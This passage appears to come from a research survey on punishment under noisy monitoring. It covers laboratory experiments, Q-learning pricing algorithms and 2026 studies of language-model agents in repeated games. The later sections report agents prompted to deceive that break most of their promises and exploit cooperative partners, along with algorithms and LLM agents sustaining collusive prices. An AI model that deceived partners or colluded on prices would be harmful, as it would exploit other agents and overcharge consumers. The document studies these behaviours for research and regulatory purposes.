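When players could see each other's intentions, cooperation returned to about the level without errors. In theory, players can then punish only deliberate defections, so those who comply are no longer punished for accidents. The change matters most at a ratio of 1.5, where no cooperative equilibrium exists if intentions are hidden.

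Most players responded to intentions. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, the player's next move matched the intention 82 per cent of the time. Players also used simpler rules. Among cooperative players, the share whose rule depended on at most the previous round rose from 43 per cent to 74 per cent at the low ratio and 81 per cent at the high one. Many players who used longer-memory rules in the earlier experiment may therefore have been trying to work out what their partner had intended.

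Some players still paid attention to accidents. At the low ratio, about 15 per cent used a rule that counted accidental defections as offences. At the high ratio, about 19 per cent retaliated only if their partner had both intended to defect and actually defected. Rand and colleagues suggest that players may punish an accident because they dislike earning less than their partner, or because they fear the partner will expect retaliation and defect first.

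### When the signal does not show who defected

Tit-for-tat and its variants require separate evidence about each partner. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, studied pairs of players who had only a shared signal, as Green and Porter's firms do. The signal was a noisy number that averaged 20 if both players cooperated, 18 if one defected and 16 if both did. The 240 students learned their earnings only when each game ended, so earnings gave no extra clue to a partner's conduct. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.9.

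In the table below, mutual defection has a payoff of 0 and mutual cooperation a payoff of 1. The second column gives the highest possible likelihood ratio for one player defecting versus both complying. The third gives the best payoff two players can reach in a symmetric equilibrium based on the signal.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest likelihood ratio | Best equilibrium payoff | Observed payoff |
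|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Payoffs fell as noise increased, but less sharply than the theory predicts. Players earned less than in the best equilibrium when the signal was good and more when it was poor. With practice, they cooperated more in the first three conditions and less in the last two.

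Students who met a new partner in every round, and so could not threaten anyone, still reached a payoff of 0.42, which is not significantly different from 0.47. Cooperation under heavy noise is therefore not evidence that threats were working. The payoff of 0.70 in the middle condition is harder to explain, because it is well above both 0.42 and the theoretical maximum. Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that random slips may play a part, since slips lower payoffs when players should mostly cooperate and raise them when players should mostly defect.

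Players' rules were simpler than the optimal trigger. In most conditions, the rule that best described their play was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and otherwise defect. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1.4, the best equilibrium required players to defect forever once the signal fell below about 15.6. While both cooperated, the signal would fall that low about once in 164 rounds. The estimates imply a similar threshold, about 15.4, for players who always opened with cooperation, though their choices varied a good deal around it. Unlike players using the optimal trigger, they went back to cooperating when the signal improved.

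### Punishing in groups despite doubt

Players in these two-person games could punish only by withholding cooperation. Experiments on larger groups often let people pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. These experiments usually use a public goods game, in which members decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. Every contribution benefits the whole group, but contributors get back less than they put in. A selfish player who knows when the game will end should neither contribute nor pay to punish anyone.

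When people can see one another's contributions accurately, many punish those who contribute little, and contributions rise. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010), in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, tested whether this still happens when the reports of contributions may be false. Groups of four played ten rounds. Each member received 20 units per round, and every unit contributed to a shared fund paid 0.4 units to each member. Members then saw a report of each other member's contribution. A false report showed a random amount. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target.

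The researchers expected people to punish less when they trusted the reports less, but the opposite happened.

| Accurate reports | Can members punish? | How often they punished | Units spent when punishing | Contribution | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | – | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

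When half the reports were false, members punished twice as often as when reports were accurate, though a little more mildly each time. Groups that could punish earned significantly less than groups that could not, even though punishing was optional. Contributions were somewhat higher with punishment, but the difference was not significant and did not cover the cost of punishing.

Punishment lost most of its benefit when one report in ten was false. In the last five rounds, groups with punishment achieved 69 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when all reports were accurate, but 44 per cent with one in ten false. That was not significantly more than the 34 to 37 per cent in groups without punishment.

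People reacted similarly to punishment whether or not the reports were accurate. For each point of punishment they received, members who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 units, while those who had contributed at least the average cut theirs by about 0.5 units. False reports therefore did lasting harm by directing more punishment at contributors.

The subjects responded to doubt in nearly the opposite way from the best trigger strategies, in which partners punish rarely, harshly and only on strong evidence. The comparison is loose, because the theory concerns selfish players in relationships without a known end. But Grechenig and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the law, arguing that an authority should impose the full sanction if the evidence is good enough and none otherwise. They also argue that a high standard of proof can protect a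 group from its members' readiness to punish.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied the severity of punishment. Groups of three played for 50 rounds, long enough for the benefits of deterrence to build up. In each round, each member either contributed all 20 tokens, which gave everyone in the group 10 tokens, or kept them. In the noisy condition, the public record showed 10 per cent of contributions as refusals but always showed refusals correctly. In the notation of the partnership game, α was 0.1 and β was 1. Each token spent on regular punishment took 3 tokens from the target, up to the target's earnings for that round. Each token spent on strong punishment took 6, with no limit.

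| | No punishment | Regular | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, accurate records | 5.6 | 12.4 | 17.6 |
| Contribution, noisy records | 4.0 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Earnings, accurate records | 22.8 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Earnings, noisy records | 22.0 | 19.1 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, groups earned more when punishment was more severe. With noisy records, groups under regular punishment did worst. They kept punishing throughout the 50 rounds, and their members averaged less than the 20 tokens each would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment led to much higher contributions and less than half as much spending on punishment, but each mistaken punishment cost the victim more, so average earnings were about the same as without punishment.

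The paper describes the loss from regular punishment as significant. A direct comparison of group averages does not support this (p = 0.32), although it does show that groups earned more under strong punishment than under regular punishment (p = 0.03). The safer conclusion is therefore that regular punishment did not raise earnings under noise, rather than that it lowered them. The higher earnings under strong punishment fit the theory, since strong punishment deterred more people and members used it less.

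### Why people are lenient in pairs but not in groups

People had different reasons to hold back from punishing in different games. A player who retaliates in a two-player game risks losing their partner's future cooperation. In the experiments of Grechenig and colleagues and of Ambrus and Greiner, people could punish anonymously, so their targets did not know whom to blame.

Players in pairs could also be lenient more easily, because they could wait to see whether the same partner defected again. In both group experiments, members' labels or positions changed at random between rounds, so a member who overlooked one bad report could not easily tell whether a later one concerned the same person.

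A later experiment is consistent with the second explanation. Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, gave members of five-person groups fixed labels for 20 rounds. When 10 per cent of contributions appeared as refusals, average punishment rose from 5.96 to 6.36 points, which was not a significant change. But the groups were larger and the punishment worked differently, so the fixed labels may not be the reason. An experiment that changed only the labels would be a better test.

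### Who decides on punishment

Some of the harm in groups comes from spite or revenge rather than false reports. People sometimes punish those who contribute more than average, even when they can see exactly what everyone contributed. Giving only one person the power to punish might prevent this. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, tested this over 30 rounds, with reports that were accurate 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the time. In half the groups, four contributors could punish one another. In the others, only a fifth member could punish. This member shared in the fund's benefits but could not contribute to it.

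Unlike peers in some conditions, the single authority did not target above-average contributors for punishment, but its groups cooperated no more. Contributions and earnings were similar under the two arrangements when reports were fully accurate or 50 per cent accurate. At 75 per cent, peers punished more in the first half of the game, but their groups contributed more in the second half. Noise lowered contributions in the long run under both arrangements. With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

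Majority voting worked better than individual punishment under noisy records in the 2019 experiment by Ambrus and Greiner. Each member would have earned 50 points per round if nobody had contributed or punished, and 75 if everybody had contributed and nobody had punished. With noisy records, members earned 50.9 when each could punish individually, 45.9 when the computer picked one member at random to decide for the whole group, and 58.0 when at least three of the five had to vote for a punishment. Attempts at revenge rarely won a majority, so the voting rule blocked most of them.

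Voting could not correct a false record, since every voter saw the same one. Noise lowered the earnings of groups that voted by about 7 points per round, from 65.2 with accurate records. They were the only groups whose contributions and earnings fell significantly under noise, perhaps because the others were already doing badly without it.

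## Whether learning algorithms acquire punishment strategies

People who enter a laboratory already know what cheating and retaliation are, whereas a pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error has only the actions it has tried and what they earned to learn from. Two such algorithms may settle on the same high prices either because each has learned to punish the other for undercutting or because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable.

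*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) takes two requirements for a learned punishment from the theory of repeated games. The algorithm must respond when its rival departs from their usual play, and the response must make departing unprofitable. The algorithm may also respond when nobody has cheated, as firms do in Green and Porter's model when they fight price wars after a fall in demand.

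Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, measure only how an algorithm responds to its rival's apparent behaviour. They compare the probability of each action after the rival seems to have defected with its probability after the rival seems to have cooperated, then add up the absolute differences and halve the total. An algorithm that defects after half of all signals of defection and never after a signal of cooperation scores 0.5. If up to 5 per cent of the labels "defected" and "cooperated" are wrong, the score can be up to 0.1 too low. A high score shows that the algorithm reacts to its rival, but the reaction can still be too weak to deter defection.

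### Two learners that see only the price

Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for each situation the algorithm can observe and a column for each action, and each entry estimates the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (today's profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

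The programmer chooses the weight of 0.15. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to learn more. With typical settings, the share of random choices falls to about 14 per cent after 500,000 periods and 2 per cent after a million.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported that Q-learners that see each other's prices learn to keep them high, punish price cuts for a while and then gradually return to cooperation. To test whether this behavior survives noise, the same four economists put two Q-learners in a Green–Porter market where each sees only the last price (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*).

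The price equals demand minus the firms' combined output, and production costs nothing. Demand is 290 or 310 with equal probability. Each firm chooses one of 15 outputs, from 70 to 105, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Competing firms would produce 100 each and earn 10,000 per period on average, while fully colluding firms would produce 75 each and earn 11,250. The economists ran 1,000 sessions, ending each one once the algorithms' preferred choices had not changed for 100,000 periods. The next table shows how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the fully collusive level.

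| | Steady demand | Uncertain demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithms see both outputs** | 84.16% | 79.72% |
| **Algorithms see only the price** | 89.60% | 76.25% |

Uncertain demand lowered the gain by 13.35 points when the algorithms saw only the price, and by 4.44 points when they saw both outputs. Calzolari and colleagues attribute the 8.91-point difference to imperfect monitoring. This estimate depends on the surprisingly good result for price-only algorithms under steady demand, which may reflect their smaller table (555 entries instead of 3,375). Under uncertain demand alone, the two results differ by 3.5 points.

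With five demand levels from 250 to 350, the price-only algorithms still achieved 72 per cent of the possible gain. Calculated the same way as before, the effect of imperfect monitoring is about 18 percentage points. This comparison is rougher because the new runs allowed 27 outputs, while the steady-demand figures come from the market with 15.

In theory, noise need not have reduced these firms' profits. If both produce 75, the price is always 160 or 140. If one firm produces any other amount, the price is something else at least half the time, which proves that somebody cheated. Firms this patient, with a long enough memory, could punish only after such proof and so never punish by mistake. Punishment after weak demand is therefore unnecessary in this market, although Calzolari and colleagues regard it as necessary, for Green and Porter's reason. The firms lost profit because the algorithms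 failed to learn the better strategy.

### How fading severity replaces a clock

In Green and Porter's model, a price war lasts a fixed number of periods. An algorithm that stores only the last price cannot track how long a war has lasted. If it responded to every low price with the same high output, the price would stay low and the war would never end. The algorithms' average rule avoids this because output falls smoothly as the last price rises.

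Suppose that demand stays at 300 and that both firms normally produce 87.5, which gives them 75 per cent of the gain from collusion. Each firm produces 0.4 units more than normal for every unit the last price was below normal. If one firm overproduces by 10, the price falls by 10, and both produce 4 extra units in the next period. The price is then 8 below normal, so they produce 3.2 extra units, then about 2.6, and so on. Each firm can tell from the size of the last shortfall how far the punishment has run. A fall in demand of 10 would start the same price war.

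In this example, the strength of the response determines whether cheating pays and whether the price recovers. The cheating firm gains 275 at once and loses about 870 in discounted profit during the price war. If the firms raised output by only 0.25 units per unit of price, the loss would be about 240 and cheating would pay. If they raised it by 0.5, the price would never recover. Calzolari and colleagues show that the algorithms raise output after one of them is forced to expand, but they give no figure showing whether the expansion was still profitable.

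The smooth rule is also an average over 1,000 sessions, and individual pairs learned very different rules depending on which actions they had happened to try. Under the larger demand shocks, the average rule was nearly flat at high prices and responded only to low ones, so the algorithms were lenient towards weak evidence. Extending the algorithms' memory from one price to three lowered the profit gain to 64.5 per cent, probably because the larger table takes longer to fill.

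### The dispute over observable prices

Critics have focused on the 2020 study, in which the algorithms could see each other's prices. Calvano and colleagues tested for punishment by forcing one algorithm to cut its price for one period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then returned to their earlier level. The forced cut was unprofitable.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow when one algorithm raises its price. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same reaction to a forced price increase. This reaction looks odd as a way to discourage undercutting, although, as Epivent and Lambin acknowledge, an equilibrium can include it.

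den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that strategies which do not amount to a collusive equilibrium can produce the same path of prices after a forced cut. Observing the path therefore cannot establish that punishment keeps prices high. A proper test would check every way in which one firm could deviate. They could do this in a market with two prices, but the original market had 15.

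Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn switched off learning and matched algorithms with new rivals from separate training runs. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's account, prices fell to the competitive level on average, but collusion persisted when each algorithm could remember only its own last price. Such an algorithm cannot respond directly to a rival's price, so high prices in that case did not depend on monitoring rivals for cheating.

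Lopes de Moraes and De Losso combined these tests in one audit. They trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the 2020 market, froze the rules they had learned, and first repeated the original experiment. Forcing one algorithm to cut its price for one period lowered the rival's price in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent. But forcing a price increase also lowered the rival's price, in 960 pairs.

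The return to high prices can be explained without forgiveness. Each algorithm's next price depends only on each firm's last price, which gives 225 possible combinations. Once learning stops, each combination leads to exactly one next combination, so play must eventually repeat itself. In 89 per cent of pairs, play ended in the same price or cycle from every starting point, so these pairs return to it after any disturbance. Pairs with random tables also returned to their earlier prices in 70 per cent of trials, though more slowly.

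Two other tests show that the learned rules worked poorly with unfamiliar partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the frozen algorithms with a rival that played grim trigger and started by cooperating, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and set off permanent punishment. This is better evidence about whether the algorithms respond to threats than about whether they make them. When algorithms from different pairs met, the average price fell from 67 per cent of the way between the competitive and monopoly prices to 13 per cent. This does not rule out punishment within the original pairs, since a punishment scheme may work only when both algorithms have learned it.

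Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each algorithm's most profitable strategy against its partner's frozen rule. The most damaging result is that, in all but one of the pairs, at least one algorithm could gain by switching to that strategy. Switching raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. For comparison, full collusion in this market raises profit by 51 per cent over competition. In five further pairs trained until their behaviour stabilised, as in the 2020 study, the average gain from switching was still 10.4 per cent.

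A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, which defenders of the punishment interpretation can cite as evidence. In theory, showing that one-period deviations are unprofitable also rules out profitable longer ones, provided that the test covers every situation the game could reach. The original test covered only a cut from the usual price, after which the cheating algorithm returned to its learned rule. That rule may choose poor prices after a cut, because the algorithm rarely encountered those situations in training. A cheat that planned ahead could choose better prices after the first cut.

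The choice of test also explains why Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, conclude that Q-learners do punish in the pricing game. When one algorithm cut its price for one period, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, well beyond what would maximise the rival's current profit, and the original cut lost money. The algorithms enforce high prices by that standard, but almost none of the audited pairs meet the stricter standard of equilibrium, which requires that no plan of cheating is profitable. For a regulator, the weaker standard may describe what happens while both algorithms keep their learned rules, but it doesn't show that high prices would last if a rival looked for a better plan.

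### High prices without threats

Algorithms can keep prices high simply because they stopped experimenting too soon. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this can happen to Q-learners that start with every estimate at zero. If all the firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase, that price gets a positive estimate while every untried price stays at zero. The firms then charge it forever, because they never learn that undercutting is more profitable. The same process can also leave firms permanently charging a competitive price.

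Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that high prices become locked in, counting only the case in which every firm charges the high price throughout the experimental phase. This bound does not measure how often lock-in explains high prices in simulations. They also find conditions under which a learned table amounts to grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. In principle, Q-learning can therefore produce either real punishment or firms that have not discovered a better option.

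Learning can also link the algorithms' mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, a 2022 paper by Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza, algorithms are slow to discover the value of competing, so collusion looks more attractive to both. Keeping prices high this way depends little on monitoring.

To test how much punishment matters, Sivachandran and Paleja tried to remove it by lowering the reward of Q-learners whose choices depended on whether the rival had defected. Collusion fell substantially in both price and output games. But their method also steers the algorithms towards competitive play, so not all of the fall is evidence that threats had kept prices high.

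It is also unclear how far these results apply outside simulations. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

### What noise changes

The 2026 audit of Q-learning pairs used observable prices. Nobody has yet applied the same tests to the Green–Porter learners, and the results could differ. Their average rule lowers output when the price is unexpectedly high, so on average they would respond to a rival's output cut by cutting their own output instead of starting a price war. Individual pairs may behave differently.

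Their return to collusion is less informative because the rule in the illustration brings output back to normal after any disturbance, even if the punishment was too weak to deter the firm that caused it.

Calzolari and colleagues matched their trained algorithms with new partners but let them keep learning. The profit gain fell from 75 to about 40 per cent, then rose above 60 per cent after a few thousand periods. In the earlier experiment with observable prices, rematching cut the gain from 85 to about 20 per cent. Rules based on a single price may transfer better between partners, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

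Tran and Yu test the effect of noise more directly, in a different market. Their traders know what an asset is worth and can earn more together by trading less aggressively. Other people's random orders also move the price, which hides how aggressively each trader has traded. Q-learners in this market held back almost as much as a cartel would. But when Tran and Yu forced one of them to trade more aggressively for a period, its rival did not react, and the deviation was profitable. With a tenth of the noise, the rival reacted weakly and the deviation was still profitable.

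Noise made the traders hold back without any punishment. If an aggressive order coincides with bad luck, a Q-learner lowers its estimate of that order's value and may never try it again. Traders that valued only current profit held back even more, although a threat of future punishment could not influence them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dou and colleagues in which threats sustained collusion only under some market conditions and shared learning errors sustained it under others. High profits under noise are therefore especially weak evidence that an algorithm has learned a trigger strategy.

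Noise can also make it harder for algorithms to resume cooperation. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied algorithms that keep one estimate for each action and have no memory of the last period. After a spell of mutual defection, an algorithm that tries cooperation alone gets a poor payoff and goes back to defecting, so both have to try it at about the same time. Random payoffs disrupt this timing, and shocks that only one player experiences disrupt it most because they move the two sets of estimates apart.

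Compte's remedy is to add a fixed bonus to the estimate for cooperation. This works like leniency, since it stops a few bad results from ending cooperation. Each player chooses the bonus that maximises its own long-run payoff, given the other's choice, so a selfish player has reason to adopt it. With these bonuses, cooperation was about as common under private shocks as under steady payoffs.

Demand changes that the algorithms observe do not cause the same confusion. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) reports that very patient Q-learners kept prices constant through booms and slumps and punished deviations effectively. Less patient Q-learners set lower prices during booms, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts.

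### Building the trigger in

A designer can program the trigger for punishing cheating directly and have the agent learn only the strategies it switches between. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) built agents that judge a partner only by the rewards the agents themselves have received. For each game, they used deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn from reward, to train a cooperative strategy that maximised the two players' combined reward and a selfish one that maximised the agent's own. The agent uses the cooperative strategy while its average reward stays above a threshold and the selfish one otherwise.

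The threshold lies slightly below the reward from mutual cooperation:

threshold = (1 − s) × reward when both cooperate + s × reward when only the agent cooperates.

A larger slack s makes the agent more lenient. In the partnership game, a slack of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85. A partner could defect in up to 5 per cent of periods without pushing the long-run average below that threshold, much as a manager under a review strategy can shirk within the margin allowed for bad luck.

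With the earlier payoffs of 2.5 after a good signal and −2.5 after a bad one, two compliers' average payoffs fall below the threshold when more than 13 per cent of signals have been bad. If α = 0.1, the chance of this is about 12 per cent at period 100 and about one in a thousand at period 1,000. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the agent eventually settles into cooperation with a partner that always cooperates. They also prove that a partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold cannot earn more in the long run than it would from mutual defection.

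These guarantees do not cover two agents that both use the rule. In the partnership game, an agent that fell below the threshold through bad luck could start to defect and push its partner below it too. Both would then earn 0, so their averages would keep falling and neither would return to cooperation. To reduce early false alarms, Peysakhovich and Lerer simulated many games between cooperators and based the threshold at each date mainly on the 10th percentile of total payoffs. Raising this percentile would catch more defectors but also punish more cooperators.

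The agents played a fishing game in which two players on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but if a player lets them swim across, they mature and are worth 3 to the other player. The agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and quickly stopped defectors from taking full advantage of them.

The main weakness appeared in a version of the video game Pong. When a player scores, that player gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so both do best by never scoring. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, which is the same average loss. The comparison agent watches each action, estimates the partner's expected gain from it, and punishes long enough to cancel that gain.

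| Game and agent | Payoff against its own kind | Payoff against a defector, relative to defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard, judges rewards** | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| **Standard, judges actions** | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| **Risky, judges rewards** | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| **Risky, judges actions** | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In the standard game, the simple reward rule did at least as well as the more computationally demanding alternative. In the risky game it failed to deter defection, because a defector could score many times before the agent suffered a loss, and the games' 1,000 steps were too few for luck to average out. Judging actions avoids this problem, much as showing people their partner's intentions did in the laboratory, but it requires the agent to see the actions and predict their consequences, which the agent could not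 do in the fishing game.

The reward rule also doesn't limit the chance of ever punishing a cooperator. The continuous test that Capitaine and colleagues proposed in 2026 does limit it, though it too requires seeing the other players' actions.

A designer can choose a training partner that makes punishment worthwhile instead of writing the punishment into the algorithm. Tran and Yu used a scripted rival that often undercut the monopoly price unless a costly price war deterred it for ten periods. Q-learners learned to fight the price war in 49 of 50 runs, while small language models never learned to do so unaided because they hardly ever tried it. The Q-learners needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. But when Tran and Yu paired each trained Q-learner with a copy of itself, only 10 of the 50 pairs kept prices high and made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable.

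## What the models imply for AI agents that punish on imperfect detection

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with an empty table, an agent built on a language model can retaliate, apologise or forgive in its first game, because its training text contains many examples of people doing so. Experimenters describe the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with a move, often after writing out its reasoning. Experiments from 2026 show that these agents differ widely in how they respond to a defection, and that their responses depend heavily on the evidence they receive.

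### Language models after a defection

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution errors, in which the software reversed one intended move in ten. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google. Games lasted 30 rounds, although the prompt said that each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another. In half the games, the agents could send each other a one-sentence message every round. The prompt also told each agent to be neutral (interested only in its own payoff), benevolent or deceptive.

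Mutual cooperation paid each agent 3 and mutual defection paid each 1, while a lone defector got 5 and its victim 0. Cooperation was feasible with those payoffs, since grim trigger is an equilibrium even at that error rate. Yet after mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation only 9 per cent of the time without messages and 22 per cent of the time with them.

In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then took turns retaliating, as tit-for-tat players do after an accidental defection, and eventually both defected permanently. In a game with messages, an agent wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped both could cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in the next round. Ending a punishment early should weaken the threat, as it would in Green and Porter's cartel. Cooperation rose anyway, perhaps because this kind of retaliation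 had never deterred defection.

The messages were useful because most agents kept their word. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, but deceptive agents broke 84 per cent. In the two-player game, a deceived partner could stop cooperating, and deceptive agents earned low payoffs. In a second game, four agents shared a resource that some of them had to maintain. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the payoff of each benevolent agent fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The benevolent agents could hurt the deceptive one only by letting the resource decay, which would also have hurt them.

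Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, looked for something like contrition in four larger models, each playing against a copy of itself. The experimenters told both agents how the last round had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, saw what the other had decided, and made one more move. In one version, an agent that apologised could also compensate the other by taking over some of its penalty points. The table covers agents that had just defected while the other cooperated, which gave the defector no penalty points and the other agent 10. The last two columns cover only apologies that came with compensation.

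| Model | Apologies with compensation | Average compensation | Both cooperated next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 3% |

Compensation was therefore not a reliable sign that cooperation would resume. When Claude apologised without paying, both agents cooperated next in 9 of 16 trials, a higher rate than when it paid. The models chose whether to pay, so these figures cannot show what effect payment had.

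When apologies required no sacrifice, the models' behaviour was closer to contrite tit-for-tat. After defecting alone and apologising, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96 per cent of the time, but its victim cooperated only 66 per cent of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 99 and 46 per cent. In many of these pairs, the offender cooperated while the victim defected, as contrite tit-for-tat requires. The experiment stopped after that move, so it does not show whether the victims would then have returned to cooperation. It was also clear who had defected, whereas contrition fails when an agent has no information that it appeared to defect.

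Language can also introduce errors. In one exchange, both Claude agents proposed to "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option for defection, and both then chose it. Even a perfectly accurate record of their moves would show two defections but not the misunderstanding behind them.

### Whom the agents punish and what they can see

AI agents can punish poorly even when their evidence is accurate. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents play ten rounds of a public goods game with the same stakes as the one Grechenig and colleagues used. The agents saw every contribution correctly and could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another member. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, the chance to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of a possible 20. In groups of Qwen 2.5 models, it lowered them slightly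 at every model size.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment, which gives everyone a reason to contribute less. Revenge does not explain this, because the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted the punishment it gave in the next. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Teo warns that the pattern changed with the wording of the prompt, and these models are small by current standards. The result still matters to designers, because a better detector would not help agents that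 punish the wrong behaviour.

Agents also have trouble with evidence that does not identify anyone. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents choose how much to produce in a Cournot game. With two agents, each would produce 5 in the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 if they maximised their joint profit. The agents moved from 5 to 3.75 within five rounds. The researchers then made one agent produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat, and the other raised its output to 5. When the cheating agent cut back to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75.

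This looks like a one-round price war followed by forgiveness. But the prompt for a companion game told agents to punish exploitation, so instructions may explain the retaliation. In larger groups, the agents cooperated when they could see each member's output and behaved erratically when they could see only the total. The total contained no noise, but the agents could not tell from it who had overproduced.

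Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied what two agents running a version of DeepSeek-R1 could see in a pricing game. The agents settled on prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level when both could see past prices, but only 7 per cent above it when one of them could see only its own price, demand and profit. In a typical run, that agent held its price at $1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices, and the rival then undercut it at $1.55.

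Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model that has missed defections but no false alarms. In the partnership game, their condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2β), where β is the probability that an agent's partner detects a defection. Agents therefore need a discount factor of at least 1/3 when detection is perfect and 1/2 when their partner catches half of all defections. The experiment fits this prediction only loosely, because the agents were limited by their ability to interpret the evidence rather than by randomness in it. Demand depended only on the two prices, so a seller that knew the demand formula could have worked out its rival's price from its own sales, but the agents did not know the formula. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini, the price rise again fell by 15 percentage points, from 57 to 42 per cent, but most of it remained.

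*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast. Agents that received raw market histories, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high, while agents that received summaries of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. The second group also set prices less often and chose a range of prices instead of a single one, so the difference in evidence may not explain the contrast in prices.

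High prices alone do not show that language models or Q-learners threaten one another. Some evidence suggests that fear of retaliation matters. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues returned finished games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with ones expressing worry about starting a price war. The agent then charged significantly more. Fear of a price war can therefore raise prices whether or not the rival would start one.

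In Garra's own experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning in the prompt lowered prices somewhat, but prices came close to the competitive level when Garra changed the agents' profits to reflect the damages a cartel could expect to pay.

### The case for punishing on doubtful evidence

Tirapongprasert and colleagues place their work in cooperative AI, the study of how AI agents get along with one another and with people. They treat keeping a group of agents well behaved as a separate problem from aligning each agent. One approach is to have the agents enforce agreements among themselves. The repeated-game models imply that if the agents comply because they fear punishment, and detection sometimes errs, they must be prepared to punish agents that did nothing wrong.

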